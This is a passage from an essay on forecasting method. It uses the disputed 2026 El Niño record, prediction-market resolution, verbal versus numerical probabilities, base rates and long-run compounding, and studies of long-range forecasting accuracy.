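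Hausfather calculated his July numbers with both indexes. Switching to the relative index lowered the chance of a record from about 91 percent to about 77 percent, although the model runs were the same. It also changed the record to beat from 2015–16 to 1982–83, which peaked at 2.69 °C in a single month.

NOAA's own forecasts came with a threshold, a list of seasons and a source. A record meant a three-month average of at least 2.5 °C on the relative index, higher than any El Niño since 1950. On 8 October, the Climate Prediction Center's *El Niño/Southern Oscillation (ENSO) Diagnostic Discussion* (2026), a monthly NOAA bulletin, gave a record a 54 percent chance for September to November, 83 percent for October to December and 70 percent for November to January. In the November bulletin, the center lowered the last two figures to about 60 percent each. Because the threshold and the seasons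 had stayed the same, any reader could see that the forecasters had become less confident.

### Two official answers

On 3 December the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, announced that the El Niño had broken the record. WMO's *Record-breaking El Niño set to continue until at least March 2027* (2026) includes the key message "This is the strongest event since start of modern records in 1950". The Met Office's *Record-Breaking El Niño Surpasses Previous Benchmarks* (2026) had already called the event the strongest in the observational record.

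NOAA's index had not reached its threshold. The Climate Prediction Center's *ENSO* (2026), a set of slides dated 30 November, gives 2.0 °C for August to October, the latest three months available, which is half a degree short of a record. WMO's *El Niño/La Niña Update (November 2026)* (2026) reports that the El Niño reached "exceptional intensity" in those same three months.

WMO doesn't name an index in its key message, but it probably relied on plain Niño 3.4. Its *Global Seasonal Climate Update for September-October-November 2026* (2026) uses that index for its forecast, and a WMO press release quoted by Down To Earth (2026) calls the index "widely used". The release put the July anomaly at 2.0 °C, while CVF-V20's *El Niño is now near certain to be very strong* (2026) reports a NOAA figure of 1.4 °C for the same month. The gap was wider in September. Keating's *‘Simply staggering’* (2026)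 gives a Niño 3.4 anomaly of 2.84 °C, the highest for any month since records began in the mid-1800s, while NOAA's relative figure was 2.1 °C.

So by early December the 2026 El Niño had broken some records and not others:

| Measure | 2026 figure | Record to beat | Broken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niño 3.4, one day | 3.11 °C (18 September) | Satellite-era high, set in 2015 | Yes |
| Niño 3.4, one month | 2.84 °C (September) | 2.75 °C (2015–16) | Yes |
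| Relative index, one month | 2.5 °C (October) | 2.69 °C (1982–83) | Not by October |
| Relative index, three months | 2.0 °C (August–October) | 2.5 °C | Not by October |

These figures come from several temperature datasets, so a gap of one or two tenths of a degree may not mean much. But the difference between the plain and the relative index is far larger than that. WMO and NOAA were almost certainly measuring different things, so they do not contradict each other.

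NOAA's figures may still show a record. With September at 2.1 °C and October at 2.5 °C, November would have to reach 2.9 °C for the three months to average 2.5 °C. The October to December average would also be 2.5 °C if November and December matched October. This is only a rough guide, because NOAA calculates its monthly and three-month figures from different datasets. The October to December value will not be available before January.

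"The strongest El Niño on record" is not yet a checkable claim because it leaves out the index, the averaging period and the year the record starts. The starting year could matter in a close case. Hausfather puts the El Niño of 1877–78 at 2.73 °C, almost the same as 2015–16, though the 1877–78 measurements came from ships of the time.

The sources changed during the year too. A question written in January 2026 about "NOAA's official El Niño index" would have meant a different index by February. Then in August, with the El Niño already strengthening, NOAA moved its relative index to a new version of the underlying sea-temperature data because its data centre was discontinuing the old one. A saved link to the former table, the Climate Prediction Center's *Cold & Warm Episodes by Season*, led to a notice that the page had moved. NOAA limited the disruption about as much as it could by keeping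 the old indices going and leaving both versions of the relative table online, but a forecaster can't count on every agency to do that for 25 years.

A version that passes the clairvoyance test might read: "The Climate Prediction Center's Relative Oceanic Niño Index, rounded to one decimal place, will be 2.5 °C or higher for October–December 2026 or November 2026–January 2027. The source is the center's table based on version 6 of the sea-temperature data, as it stands on 1 March 2027, or the last published copy if the center has withdrawn the table by then."

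The writer still had to choose between a fixed number and a comparison with past values. The figure of 2.5 °C stands in for "higher than any El Niño since 1950", but if NOAA revises its data, the earlier peaks may change too. A fixed number is simpler to check, though a comparison with every earlier value in the same table is closer to what people mean by a record.

### When the letter and the spirit disagree

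Disputes are more common, and more bitter, when money depends on the answer. In 2025 the prediction market Polymarket, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, ran a question on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He had dressed in military style since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. In late June he wore a black jacket, matching trousers and a collared shirt to a NATO summit in The Hague.

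Several news outlets called it a suit. It also met the usual definition, a jacket and trousers cut from the same cloth. But it didn't look much like the suits of the other leaders, and anyone who had read the question as "Will he give up his wartime dress?" could reasonably answer no. The rules left the decision to a consensus of credible reporting, but didn't define a suit, list the outlets that counted or specify how many made a consensus. Polymarket leaves disputed questions to a vote among holders of a digital token called UMA, and in July they settled on "No". By then people had traded more than $200 million on the question. Some losing bettors complained that large token holders could vote on questions they had bet on.

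Everyone in this dispute had seen the same photographs. A rule that three of five named outlets had to call the outfit a suit would have settled it within a day or two. It also helps to state the question's purpose, and to say in advance whether the wording or the purpose takes precedence if they conflict. When people are betting money, the wording is usually safer, since traders can read it before they bet. For a forecast meant to inform a decision, the purpose may be a better guide, provided that the person who interprets it has no stake in the answer.

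### When the easy question isn't the important one

A serious objection is that the easiest claims to settle are often not the ones that matter. People usually want to know whether crops will fail, not whether an index reaches 2.5 °C. Muehlhauser writes that most forecasts staff made about grants at his employer, Open Philanthropy, were imprecise, because stating the most important factors precisely was nearly impossible or would have taken far too much work. As a result, the staff couldn't learn much from the forecasts afterwards.

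One way to make a vague claim checkable is to name a judge. The forecaster writes the claim, adds examples of what would and wouldn't count, and forecasts the judge's verdict. Muehlhauser gives an example from the forecasting site Metaculus, about whether two groups of inventors would produce fairly convincing evidence by the end of 2018 that their "low-energy nuclear reactions" gave off excess heat. "Fairly convincing" is vague, but two people named in the question would decide whether the evidence qualified, and three named physicists would vote if those two disagreed.

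Judges are expensive, and the forecaster has to predict how they will rule as well as what will happen. They may also be unwilling or unable to rule when the claim comes due. For a claim about 2050, it would be wiser to name the holder of an office, such as the head of a national academy, than a particular person, who may have died by then.

The other answer is to ask several precise questions that together cover the broad one. Experts in Tetlock's earlier study predicted specific outcomes rather than whether a country would be "stable". Each expert considered four countries and, on average, 17 outcomes for each, most of them split into three possible futures. For less stable governments, these included whether the leaders would lose power or face a coup attempt or major rebellion, whether sectarian violence would rise, and whether the borders would change. No single outcome is enough to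 show that a country is stable, but one that did badly on most of them was plainly unstable.

The same approach works for the 2026 El Niño. "This El Niño will hurt," WMO's secretary-general, Celeste Saulo, told reporters, according to Dixon (2026), in *UN Issues Stark 2027 Warning Over Record El Niño*. That matters far more than the index, and a stranger couldn't settle it. The questions below come closer, because they follow the harm from the ocean to people's meals. (A real set would also need dates for the editions and fallbacks.)

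| Question | What it covers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Will the relative index reach 2.5 °C for October–December 2026? | Strength of the event | Climate Prediction Center |
| Will 2027 be the warmest year since 1850? | Heat | Berkeley Earth |
| Will South Africa's 2027 maize harvest be at least 20 percent below that of 2026? | Crops | South Africa's Crop Estimates Committee |
| Will world food prices in June 2027 be at least 10 percent above those of June 2026? | Cost of food | The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's price index |
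| Will more people in southern Africa face crisis-level hunger in 2027 than in 2026? | Hunger | The annual Global Report on Food Crises |

Forecasters can already give odds on some of these questions. NOAA's November figure for the first is about 60 percent, and Keating reports that Carbon Brief estimates a 96 percent chance that 2027 will be the warmest year on record. The answers to the early questions will also give a first hint about the later ones.

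To link the questions, the forecaster estimates how much the answer to one would change the odds of another. Suppose she thinks the maize harvest has a 45 percent chance of falling that far if the index breaks the record, and a 30 percent chance if it doesn't. With a 60 percent chance of a record, her overall chance for the harvest has to be

0.6 × 45% + 0.4 × 30% = 39%

If she had written 50 percent, at least one of her four numbers would be wrong, and she could find the mistake before the harvest. The gap between 45 and 30 also shows how useful the easy question is. Had she written 40 and 39 percent, a farmer would learn almost nothing from the record, even if NOAA could settle the question neatly. NOAA cautions that even a very strong El Niño makes the usual weather effects more likely but doesn't guarantee them.

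A set of questions like this can still misjudge the damage El Niño does. Food prices may rise because of a war, and the questions above would overlook a disastrous flood in Peru. To reduce the chance of blaming El Niño for other price rises, the forecaster can ask about several crops and regions, including some that El Niño seldom affects. To account for damage the other questions overlook, she can add one that relies on judgment, such as whether a named panel will rate the worldwide damage as greater than in 1997–98. She should also write down beforehand which combination of answers would count as "it hurt", perhaps any three of the five. Otherwise, in 2028, she could count only the questions that supported her forecast.

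## Give odds as numbers and start from a baseline

If a forecaster gives her odds on El Niño and on the maize harvest as numbers, she and her readers can check whether the two contradict each other, which they can't do if she calls both outcomes "quite possible".

Vague odds can also mislead the person who has to act on them. In 1961 President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed forces, to assess a plan to overthrow Fidel Castro by landing Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts how the chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30 percent but wrote to Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The report's author, Brigadier General David Gray, expected readers to take "fair" to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean that the odds were favourable.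 The invasion failed, and Gray was still troubled in 1977 that he had not insisted on figures. Kennedy might still have gone ahead if he had seen the figure, but he would have known that his advisers thought the plan was more likely to fail than succeed.

### How differently people read the same word

*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites research reviews suggesting that most people read a word like "likely" in much the same way each time, but that its meaning varies from person to person. One reader may take it to mean a chance of at least 50 percent, and another at least 75 percent.

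Organisations try to solve this by publishing official meanings, but these differ too. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists several for "likely". It means 66 to 90 percent at the European Food Safety Authority, 66 to 100 percent at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, 60 to 90 percent at NATO and 55 to 80 percent in US intelligence reports. An event with a 58 percent chance is therefore "likely" by the US definition but not by the other three.

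Readers often ignore the official meanings anyway. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports, such as one predicting that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" keep getting worse. Participants estimated the lowest and highest probabilities the writer had in mind, and the researchers measured how much each range overlapped with the official one. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15 percent and the official range is 5 to 20 percent, the two ranges share 10 points out of a combined span of 19, an overlap of 53 percent.

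The average overlap was 32 percent for people who saw only the words. Neither a link to the official table nor a definition that appeared when the reader pointed at the word helped much. Printing the range in brackets after the word raised the overlap to 66 percent. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes another experiment, with 1,202 people, in which readers did better with numerical ranges, with or without the words, than with words alone. A forecaster can therefore keep using the word "likely" as long as the number is next to it.

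### What rounding costs

Numbers are clearer than words, but not necessarily more accurate. If an analyst can't tell a 60 percent chance from a 70 percent chance, a word that covers both is just as informative. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asked what the difference between the two could be "beyond greater conviction".

Friedman and colleagues tested this with forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a team in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers made 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would set off a nuclear bomb before a given date. The researchers rounded each forecast to the midpoint of the range that a common verbal expression would cover, and compared the Brier scores before and after rounding.

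Suppose a forecaster says 95 percent, but her forecast is then rounded to low, medium or high confidence. High confidence covers 67 to 100 percent, so her forecast becomes the midpoint, 83.3 percent. If the event happens, her score worsens from 0.0025 to 0.028. If it doesn't, her score improves from 0.90 to 0.69. Rounding therefore hurts forecasters whose confidence is justified and helps those who are too sure of themselves. We can learn which effect is larger overall only by rounding actual forecasts and comparing the scores.

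On the typical (median) question, rounding made scores worse by these amounts:

| Forecasters | Two categories | Three categories | Seven equal categories | Seven official US categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 22.1% | 7.3% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Untrained, working alone | 9.9% | 3.6% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Trained, working in groups | 30.1% | 11.0% | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| Superforecasters | 141.7% | 54.7% | 10.2% | 1.7% |

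A phrase such as "we judge that" provides only two categories, since it implies only that the claim is more likely true than false. Superforecasters were the top 2 percent of performers in each year, and they generally stayed ahead in later years. Their losses in accuracy look large in percentage terms partly because they had so little error to begin with. Their median score was 0.032, and a score 10 percent worse is still only about 0.035.

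Crude categories lost a good deal of information, while the official set of seven lost little. These figures may understate the loss, because the method assumes that everyone reads a word as the middle of its official range, and Wintle and colleagues found that people don't. But nobody in the tournament was assigned to forecast in words, so the study can't show whether people think differently when they do.

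The results also suggest roughly how finely people can distinguish probabilities. Friedman and colleagues looked for the smallest number of equal categories into which forecasts could be grouped without a detectable loss of accuracy. For superforecasters, the number averaged about 11, so each category was about 9 percentage points wide. That supports distinguishing 60 from 70 percent, but it doesn't show that anyone can distinguish 61 from 62. An hour of training in probability and working in a team were each associated with finer distinctions. Education and numeracy test scores made no detectable difference after controlling for forecasting skill.

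Ordinary forecasters did worst when they gave odds near 0 or 100 percent. Rounding forecasts below about 14 percent or above 86 percent to the middle of those ranges improved ordinary forecasters' typical Brier scores very slightly and their logarithmic scores by 7.5 percent, but it made superforecasters' scores worse. Someone without a track record should therefore have a good reason, such as a low base rate, before giving odds that extreme.

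### Is it false precision?

The US National Intelligence Council said in 2007 that it avoided exact numbers because they "would imply more rigor than we intend". The tournament results are strong evidence against this reasoning for questions about the next few months. They are much weaker evidence against it for forecasts about 2050, because participants made their forecasts an average of only 76 days before the questions closed.

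Within the tournament, fine distinctions improved accuracy less at longer range. *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2015), an earlier draft of the study that used 288 questions, compares forecasts by horizon. Rounding to two categories worsened the typical score by 42 percent for forecasts made less than a month ahead, excluding the easiest ones, and by 11.5 percent for forecasts made at least 83 days ahead. Rounding to seven equal categories worsened the longer-range score by 0.7 percent, too little to distinguish from zero, though superforecasters' scores still worsened by 5.6 percent.

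Nobody has run this comparison on forecasts for 10 or 25 years ahead. If the trend continues, the difference between 60 and 65 percent may mean very little at that range. But I think small differences still matter for small probabilities, where a few points can change a decision. A flood with a 5 percent chance is five times as likely as one with a 1 percent chance, but the word "remote" covers both.

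Rounding also causes errors in later calculations. *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (Lewis, 2023) gives the example of rounding a 12 percent risk of famine to 10 percent, which makes every later figure that depends on it a sixth too low. Multiplying three probabilities that are each a sixth too low gives a result 42 percent too low.

The better way to admit doubt is to give a number and say how firm it is. Lewis calls an estimate resilient if it probably wouldn't move much when the forecaster learned more. "50 percent" for a fair coin is very resilient, while "12 percent, but a month of research could take it anywhere from 5 to 25" is not. Including the range with the number shows readers what further research might be worth.

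Official reports often blur the probability of a claim with the strength of the evidence for it. A US intelligence report on the 2016 presidential election concluded that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win. As Friedman and colleagues note, the CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" in this and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Readers can't tell whether the National Security Agency thought the claim was less probable or thought the evidence was weaker.

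In survey experiments with national security professionals, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017, *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*) found that estimating odds as numbers made the professionals' overconfidence worse, especially among the weakest forecasters. But professionals who were given numerical odds were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering information, contrary to what critics had feared.

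### From a base rate to a long-run risk

A base rate helps reduce overconfidence because it gives the forecaster a starting point other than a hunch. For example, a forecaster asked whether another country will carry out its first nuclear test between 2027 and 2050 could start with how often this has happened before. Two countries did so in the 51 years from 1975 to 2025, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006, which is a rate of about 3.9 percent a year.

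To turn a yearly risk into a risk over many years, work out the chance that the event keeps not happening. The chance of no first test in a given year is 96.1 percent. The chance of none in two years is 0.961 × 0.961, or 92.3 percent, and the chance of none in 24 years is 0.961 multiplied by itself 24 times, or 38 percent. The chance of at least one is the remaining 62 percent. In general, if p is the risk in one year and T is the number of years,

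long-run risk = 1 − (1 − p)^T

People tend to make two mistakes when they use a yearly risk to estimate the risk over several years. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1 percent yearly risk of nuclear war. Some people add up the yearly risks, and others average them, which leaves the risk at 1 percent however long the period.

| Years | Correct | Adding | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 10% | 1% |
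| 25 | 22.2% | 25% | 1% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 50% | 1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 100% | 1% |

Adding yearly probabilities is a fair shortcut while the total is small, but at 1 percent a year it gives an impossible 110 percent after 110 years. Averaging them is badly wrong from the start, because the result stays at 1 percent however long the period. Few people would average on purpose, but anyone who hears "1 percent" and stops worrying makes much the same mistake by treating the risk for one year as the risk for the whole period.

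The formula assumes a known, constant yearly risk, but forecasters seldom know the risk or whether it will stay constant. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 1.9 percent. The average is 1 percent, but the risk over a century is 9.5 percent in the first case and 85.3 percent in the second. Her overall estimate should be halfway between them, at 47 percent, well below the 63.4 percent she would get by compounding the 1 percent average. Compounding an average overstates the long-run risk whenever the true rate is uncertain.

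Compounding a short-term rate can overstate the long-term odds. Tetlock and colleagues followed 40 possible border changes from 1997. Four of them (10 percent) happened within five years. Compounding that rate over five such periods gives 41 percent in 25 years, but only nine of the 40 (23 percent) happened. Chance may explain some of the gap, since 40 cases are few. The least stable borders may also have changed first, leaving a more stable group behind. When records go back far enough, it is safer to calculate the baseline from periods as long as the forecast's horizon.

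The choice of cases matters at least as much as the arithmetic. Counting first nuclear tests from 1950 instead of 1975 adds Britain, France, China and India, which makes six in 76 years and raises the chance of another by 2050 from 62 to 86 percent. Tetlock and colleagues point out that, when estimating the chance that one particular country will go nuclear, including all 200 or so countries would shrink the base rate, because most of the additions would be extremely unlikely candidates such as Iceland and Fiji. No single list is correct, so a forecaster can try two or three reasonable ones and use the gap between the answers to judge how much the base rate narrows down the odds.

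If an event has never happened in the period that seems relevant, its base rate is zero. A rule from Laplace avoids this by adding two imaginary years to the record, one with the event and one without. At the start of 1997, 51 full years had passed without a nuclear weapon used in war, so the rule gives 1 in 53, or 1.9 percent, for the next year. For the next 25 years it gives 32 percent, less than simple compounding would, because each year without nuclear use lowers the estimate for the next. The rule is crude, since it initially treats a yearly risk of 90 percent as just as plausible as one of 1 percent, but it still gives a better starting point than zero.

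### A test over 25 years

Tetlock and colleagues collected some of the only systematic evidence on whether people can improve on such baselines over decades. In 1988, 13 forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates would officially declare itself a nuclear power, backed by at least one test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters did the same for a slightly different list of 21 and also judged the 40 possible border changes. The researchers counted forecasters as experts on a subject if it was central to their professional work. There were four proliferation experts in 1988 and 11 in 1997, along with nine experts on borders. The others were highly educated generalists.

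India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and North Korea did in 2006. The border changes included the break-up of Sudan and Russia's seizure of Ukrainian territory. The table gives the average Brier scores. The base-rate forecast had an unfair advantage because the researchers calculated it from what actually happened.

| Subject and horizon | No change | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
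|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The experts were clearly better on nuclear weapons, with an average of 0.034 across all three horizons against 0.057 for the non-experts. Most of their advantage was in discrimination. Looking 25 years ahead, they gave an average chance of 72 percent to the countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers and 9 percent to those that didn't, while the non-experts gave 52 and 13 percent. The experts were also wrong less often when they put the chance above 50 percent (23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the non-experts).

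Expertise made no real difference on borders. The experts averaged 0.097 and the non-experts 0.092, though both beat the baselines. Errors on borders grew about 2.5 times as fast with the horizon as errors on nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the physics and engineering of building a bomb give experts firmer knowledge than anyone has about why borders move. That explanation is plausible, but two subjects are too few to test it.

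Most forecasters also handled the longer horizons sensibly. Their estimates rose by an average of 4 percentage points between 5 and 10 years and another 8 points by 25 years, which fits compounding better than adding. But forecasters who gave 10 percent or more for the first five years usually raised their later estimates too little. The proliferation experts' estimates came closest to the formula.

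### How much weight the test can bear

The researchers acknowledge several weaknesses in the study. It was a side project with few forecasters and a crude measure of expertise, and people worked quickly, at about one country per minute. The scale ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, so anyone who thought a risk was 3 percent had to round it to zero or 10 percent, and 65 percent of all answers were zero. This rounding hardly affected the Brier scores, but it would have made the logarithmic scores infinite whenever an event rated zero happened, so the researchers replaced each 0 with 1 percent.

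The researchers also chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. Sceptics can object that the questions were easy and the period calm, and that any newspaper reader could have ruled out Sweden and Brazil. The experts kept their lead when the researchers looked only at the countries that did go nuclear, and when they added Iran and other countries under suspicion. The first check is weak alone because it rewards anyone who gives high odds, but the experts also had a lower rate of false alarms. A more basic limit is that only three countries changed nuclear status, so the results could look quite different if Pakistan had held back in 1998.

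In the forecasts of nuclear war, a single event could decide which group scored better. In 1997 the proliferation experts put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5 percent, and the non-experts put it at 13 percent. Nobody did, so the experts scored better. If someone had, the non-experts would have scored better, and the gap would have been widest on the logarithmic score, which is why Tetlock and colleagues recommend that score for catastrophes.

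The study is good evidence that some people can beat simple baselines 25 years ahead on at least one subject, but it doesn't show how common such subjects are. The researchers extended their results with a fitted curve, which suggests that soon after the 50-year mark, forecasts about borders would be no better than always saying 50 percent. Because the curve is fitted to only three horizons, it can't support much confidence that far out.

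### Three years of a newer tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested forecasters on a wider range of subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how the institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts between June and October 2022. They forecast threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had been settled.

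Both groups underestimated AI, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. These are the average probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
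| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These were not four independent mistakes, since the same rapid progress in language models lay behind all of them.

But both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram that year, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. The experts were closer on AI and further off on climate technology, as they would be if they simply expected faster progress in everything. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

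Both groups did much better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters failed to beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly.

The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Weak evidence suggests that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they didn't beat the trend. Tetlock and colleagues also found that combining forecasts helped, most of all at 25 years.

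The average of several forecasts never scores worse than those forecasts do on average. Suppose three people give an event chances of 10, 20 and 60 percent, which average 30 percent. If the event doesn't happen, their Brier scores average 0.137, while the averaged forecast scores 0.09 (lower is better). If it does happen, the figures are 0.537 and 0.49. The averaged forecast scores better by 0.047 either way. This gap is the variance of the three forecasts, a measure of how much they disagree, and it can't be negative. The best individual forecast may still beat the average, and averaging doesn't correct an error that everyone shares, as the AI questions showed.

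The institute had also hoped to use accuracy on the early questions to judge whose views about the distant future to trust. So far, the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of various risks by 2100 have all been close to zero. If the most accurate forecasters had been consistently more or less worried than the rest, that would have been a reason to move towards their view. The 1997 nuclear forecasts don't help either, because experts put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within a century at 40 percent and non-experts put it at 42 percent.

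This doesn't prove that skill is useless over long horizons, because the test covered only 38 questions over three years, and nobody can yet score the estimates for 2100. More questions will come due in 2030. For now, a good record on questions about next year is weak support for anyone's odds on events at the end of the century.

### When to leave the baseline

A baseline can win on average and still fail on the question that matters most. The no-change rule beat individual forecasters across the 38 questions, yet it gave no chance at all to the improvements in AI. On carbon removal it would have been almost exactly right. Which baseline to use depends on how the quantity behaves:

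| Baseline | Hard to beat when | Fails badly when |
|---|---|---|
| No change | The quantity moves slowly compared with the horizon, or the event is rare | Something pushes steadily in one direction, as greenhouse gases do to temperature |
| The trend continues | The cause of the trend is known and likely to last | Growth speeds up or reaches a limit, or people change their behaviour |
| Base rate | There are many similar cases and conditions are stable | The cases differ widely, or the event is of a new kind |

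All three are worth calculating where possible. If they agree, a forecaster needs strong evidence to forecast something different. If they are far apart, the forecast depends mostly on which one she chooses, so she should explain her choice.

For rare disasters, the base rate is a much better baseline than no change, even though the two will have nearly the same Brier score for decades. If an event has a 1 percent chance each year, a person who always says "it won't happen" will be right in 99 years out of 100 and will look wiser than someone who keeps giving a 1 percent warning, but that record doesn't help anyone decide whether to build a flood wall.

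To move away from a base rate, the forecaster needs facts that set this case apart from the others. Tetlock and colleagues think four questions may be enough to reproduce most of what the proliferation experts did. Does the country have an active weapons programme? Does it believe its survival is at risk? Could alliances or treaties reassure it? Could sanctions, military strikes or economic help persuade it to stop? Answering yes to the first two and no to the last two points to a high risk.

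One forecaster reasoned much like this in 1997, writing that India and Pakistan were "on the edge of declaring" and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested in 2006. About 12 percent of the candidates on the two lists went nuclear within 25 years. Forecasters needed to adjust that base rate for each country, including Sweden, and they needed reasons as specific as these to give Pakistan 80 percent.

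## Decide how specific to be

The more possible outcomes a forecast rules out, the more specific it is. A forecaster who in 1997 gave Pakistan an 80 percent chance of testing a nuclear weapon within 25 years could also have named the year, the test site or the number of explosions. Each detail would have made the forecast more informative but less likely to come true.

Detail lowers the odds because of the conjunction rule, which Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call perhaps the simplest law of probability. Two things together can't be more probable than either one alone:

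P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Adding a detail to a forecast lowers its probability unless the detail is certain to be true whenever the rest is. A forecast that Pakistan will test a weapon by 2022 is correct if it tests one in 1998, but also if it tests one in another year up to 2022.

### Bold claims and safe ones

Popper measured a theory's content by what it rules out, so a theory with more content is less probable before anyone tests it. He thought scientists should gladly accept this lower probability. A scientist who wanted only high probability would stick to claims that rule out almost nothing.

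General relativity was a bold theory in this sense. It implied that the sun would bend passing starlight by 1.75 seconds of arc, twice the Newtonian figure. British astronomers who photographed the eclipse of May 1919 measured about 1.6 from one site and 2.0 from another. This success was strong evidence because it would have been unlikely if the theory were false. Suppose a theory implies a certain outcome, and its rivals give that outcome a 5 percent chance. If the outcome occurs, the odds in favour of the theory rise twentyfold. If the rivals had given it a 90 percent chance, the odds would rise by only a ninth.

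People who have to act on a forecast need it to be both reliable and specific enough to guide their decision. A physicist whose bold conjecture fails has learned something and can try another, but a town that builds its flood wall for a forecast river peak of exactly 6.2 metres may flood if the forecast is wrong. The town needs a claim that is probably true, such as "the peak will stay below 7.5 metres". "The river will rise at some point" is almost certain, but it doesn't help engineers decide how high to build the wall.

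Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, state the trade-off exactly. They imagine that Latif, a student, has to choose between four law schools. Past students with the same choice went to Yale 38 percent of the time, Harvard 30, Stanford 20 and NYU 12. A false guess about Latif is worth nothing, and a true guess is worth more the more schools it rules out. The expected value of a guess is

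P × J^r

where P is the chance that the guess is true, r is the share of the schools it rules out, and J is a number, at least 1, for how much the guesser cares about detail. These are the values for four guesses, with the best in each column in bold:

| Guess | Chance | J = 1 | J = 2 | J = 4 | J = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | 38% | 0.38 | 0.64 | 1.07 | **3.59** |
| Yale or Harvard | 68% | 0.68 | 0.96 | **1.36** | 3.04 |
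| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 88% | 0.88 | **1.05** | 1.24 | 1.86 |
| One of the four | 100% | **1.00** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Someone who cares only about being right should name all four schools, while someone who cares a great deal about detail should name only Yale, even though that guess is probably false. However much someone values detail, it is never best to name a school and leave out a more likely one. For example, "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is a strange guess because it skips Harvard, even though it has a 70 percent chance of being right, slightly more than "Yale or Harvard".

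People seem to guess in roughly this way. *Experimenting With Guesses* (Quillien, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants saw a box of 12 balls in four colours and guessed the colour of one drawn at random. They could name as many colours as they liked. When there were three balls of each colour, almost everyone named all four. When nine balls were the same colour, most people named only that one. When the split was six, three, two and one, about half named one colour and half named two.

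Dorst and Mandelkern's formula fits these results well, but it fails for a box with four colours in counts of five, three, three and one. The formula predicts that most people will name two colours, whereas most named one or three, presumably because naming two would have meant choosing between two equally likely colours. Quillien and two colleagues suggest in *Lossy encoding of distributions in judgment under uncertainty* (2025) that a guess is a compressed report of a whole set of probabilities.

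A forecaster who can write down the probabilities doesn't need to reduce them to a single guess. "Yale 38 percent, Harvard 30, Stanford 20, NYU 12" is more informative than any of the guesses and doesn't treat any school as certain. The same approach works for quantities. Someone forecasting the number of days of 40 °C or more at Seville airport from 2041 to 2050 might give a 90 percent chance of at least 200, a 55 percent chance of at least 300 and a 10 percent chance of at least 400. (These odds are invented.) The three claims range from safe to bold, and a reader can use whichever one matters for her decision and later grade them all with a proper scoring rule.

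### What each detail costs

If the details of a forecast are independent, the chance that they all come true is the product of their individual chances. If each detail has an 80 percent chance, five details will all come true about 33 percent of the time, and ten will all come true about 11 percent of the time.

| Chance of each detail | All of 5 | All of 10 | All of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
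| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

For ten independent details to have an even chance of all coming true, each would need a probability of about 93 percent. AI 2027, a detailed 2025 account of how AI might develop, has far more than ten details, so some were almost certain to be wrong. The forecaster may still have done well. If ten details have an 80 percent chance each, eight of them will come true on average.

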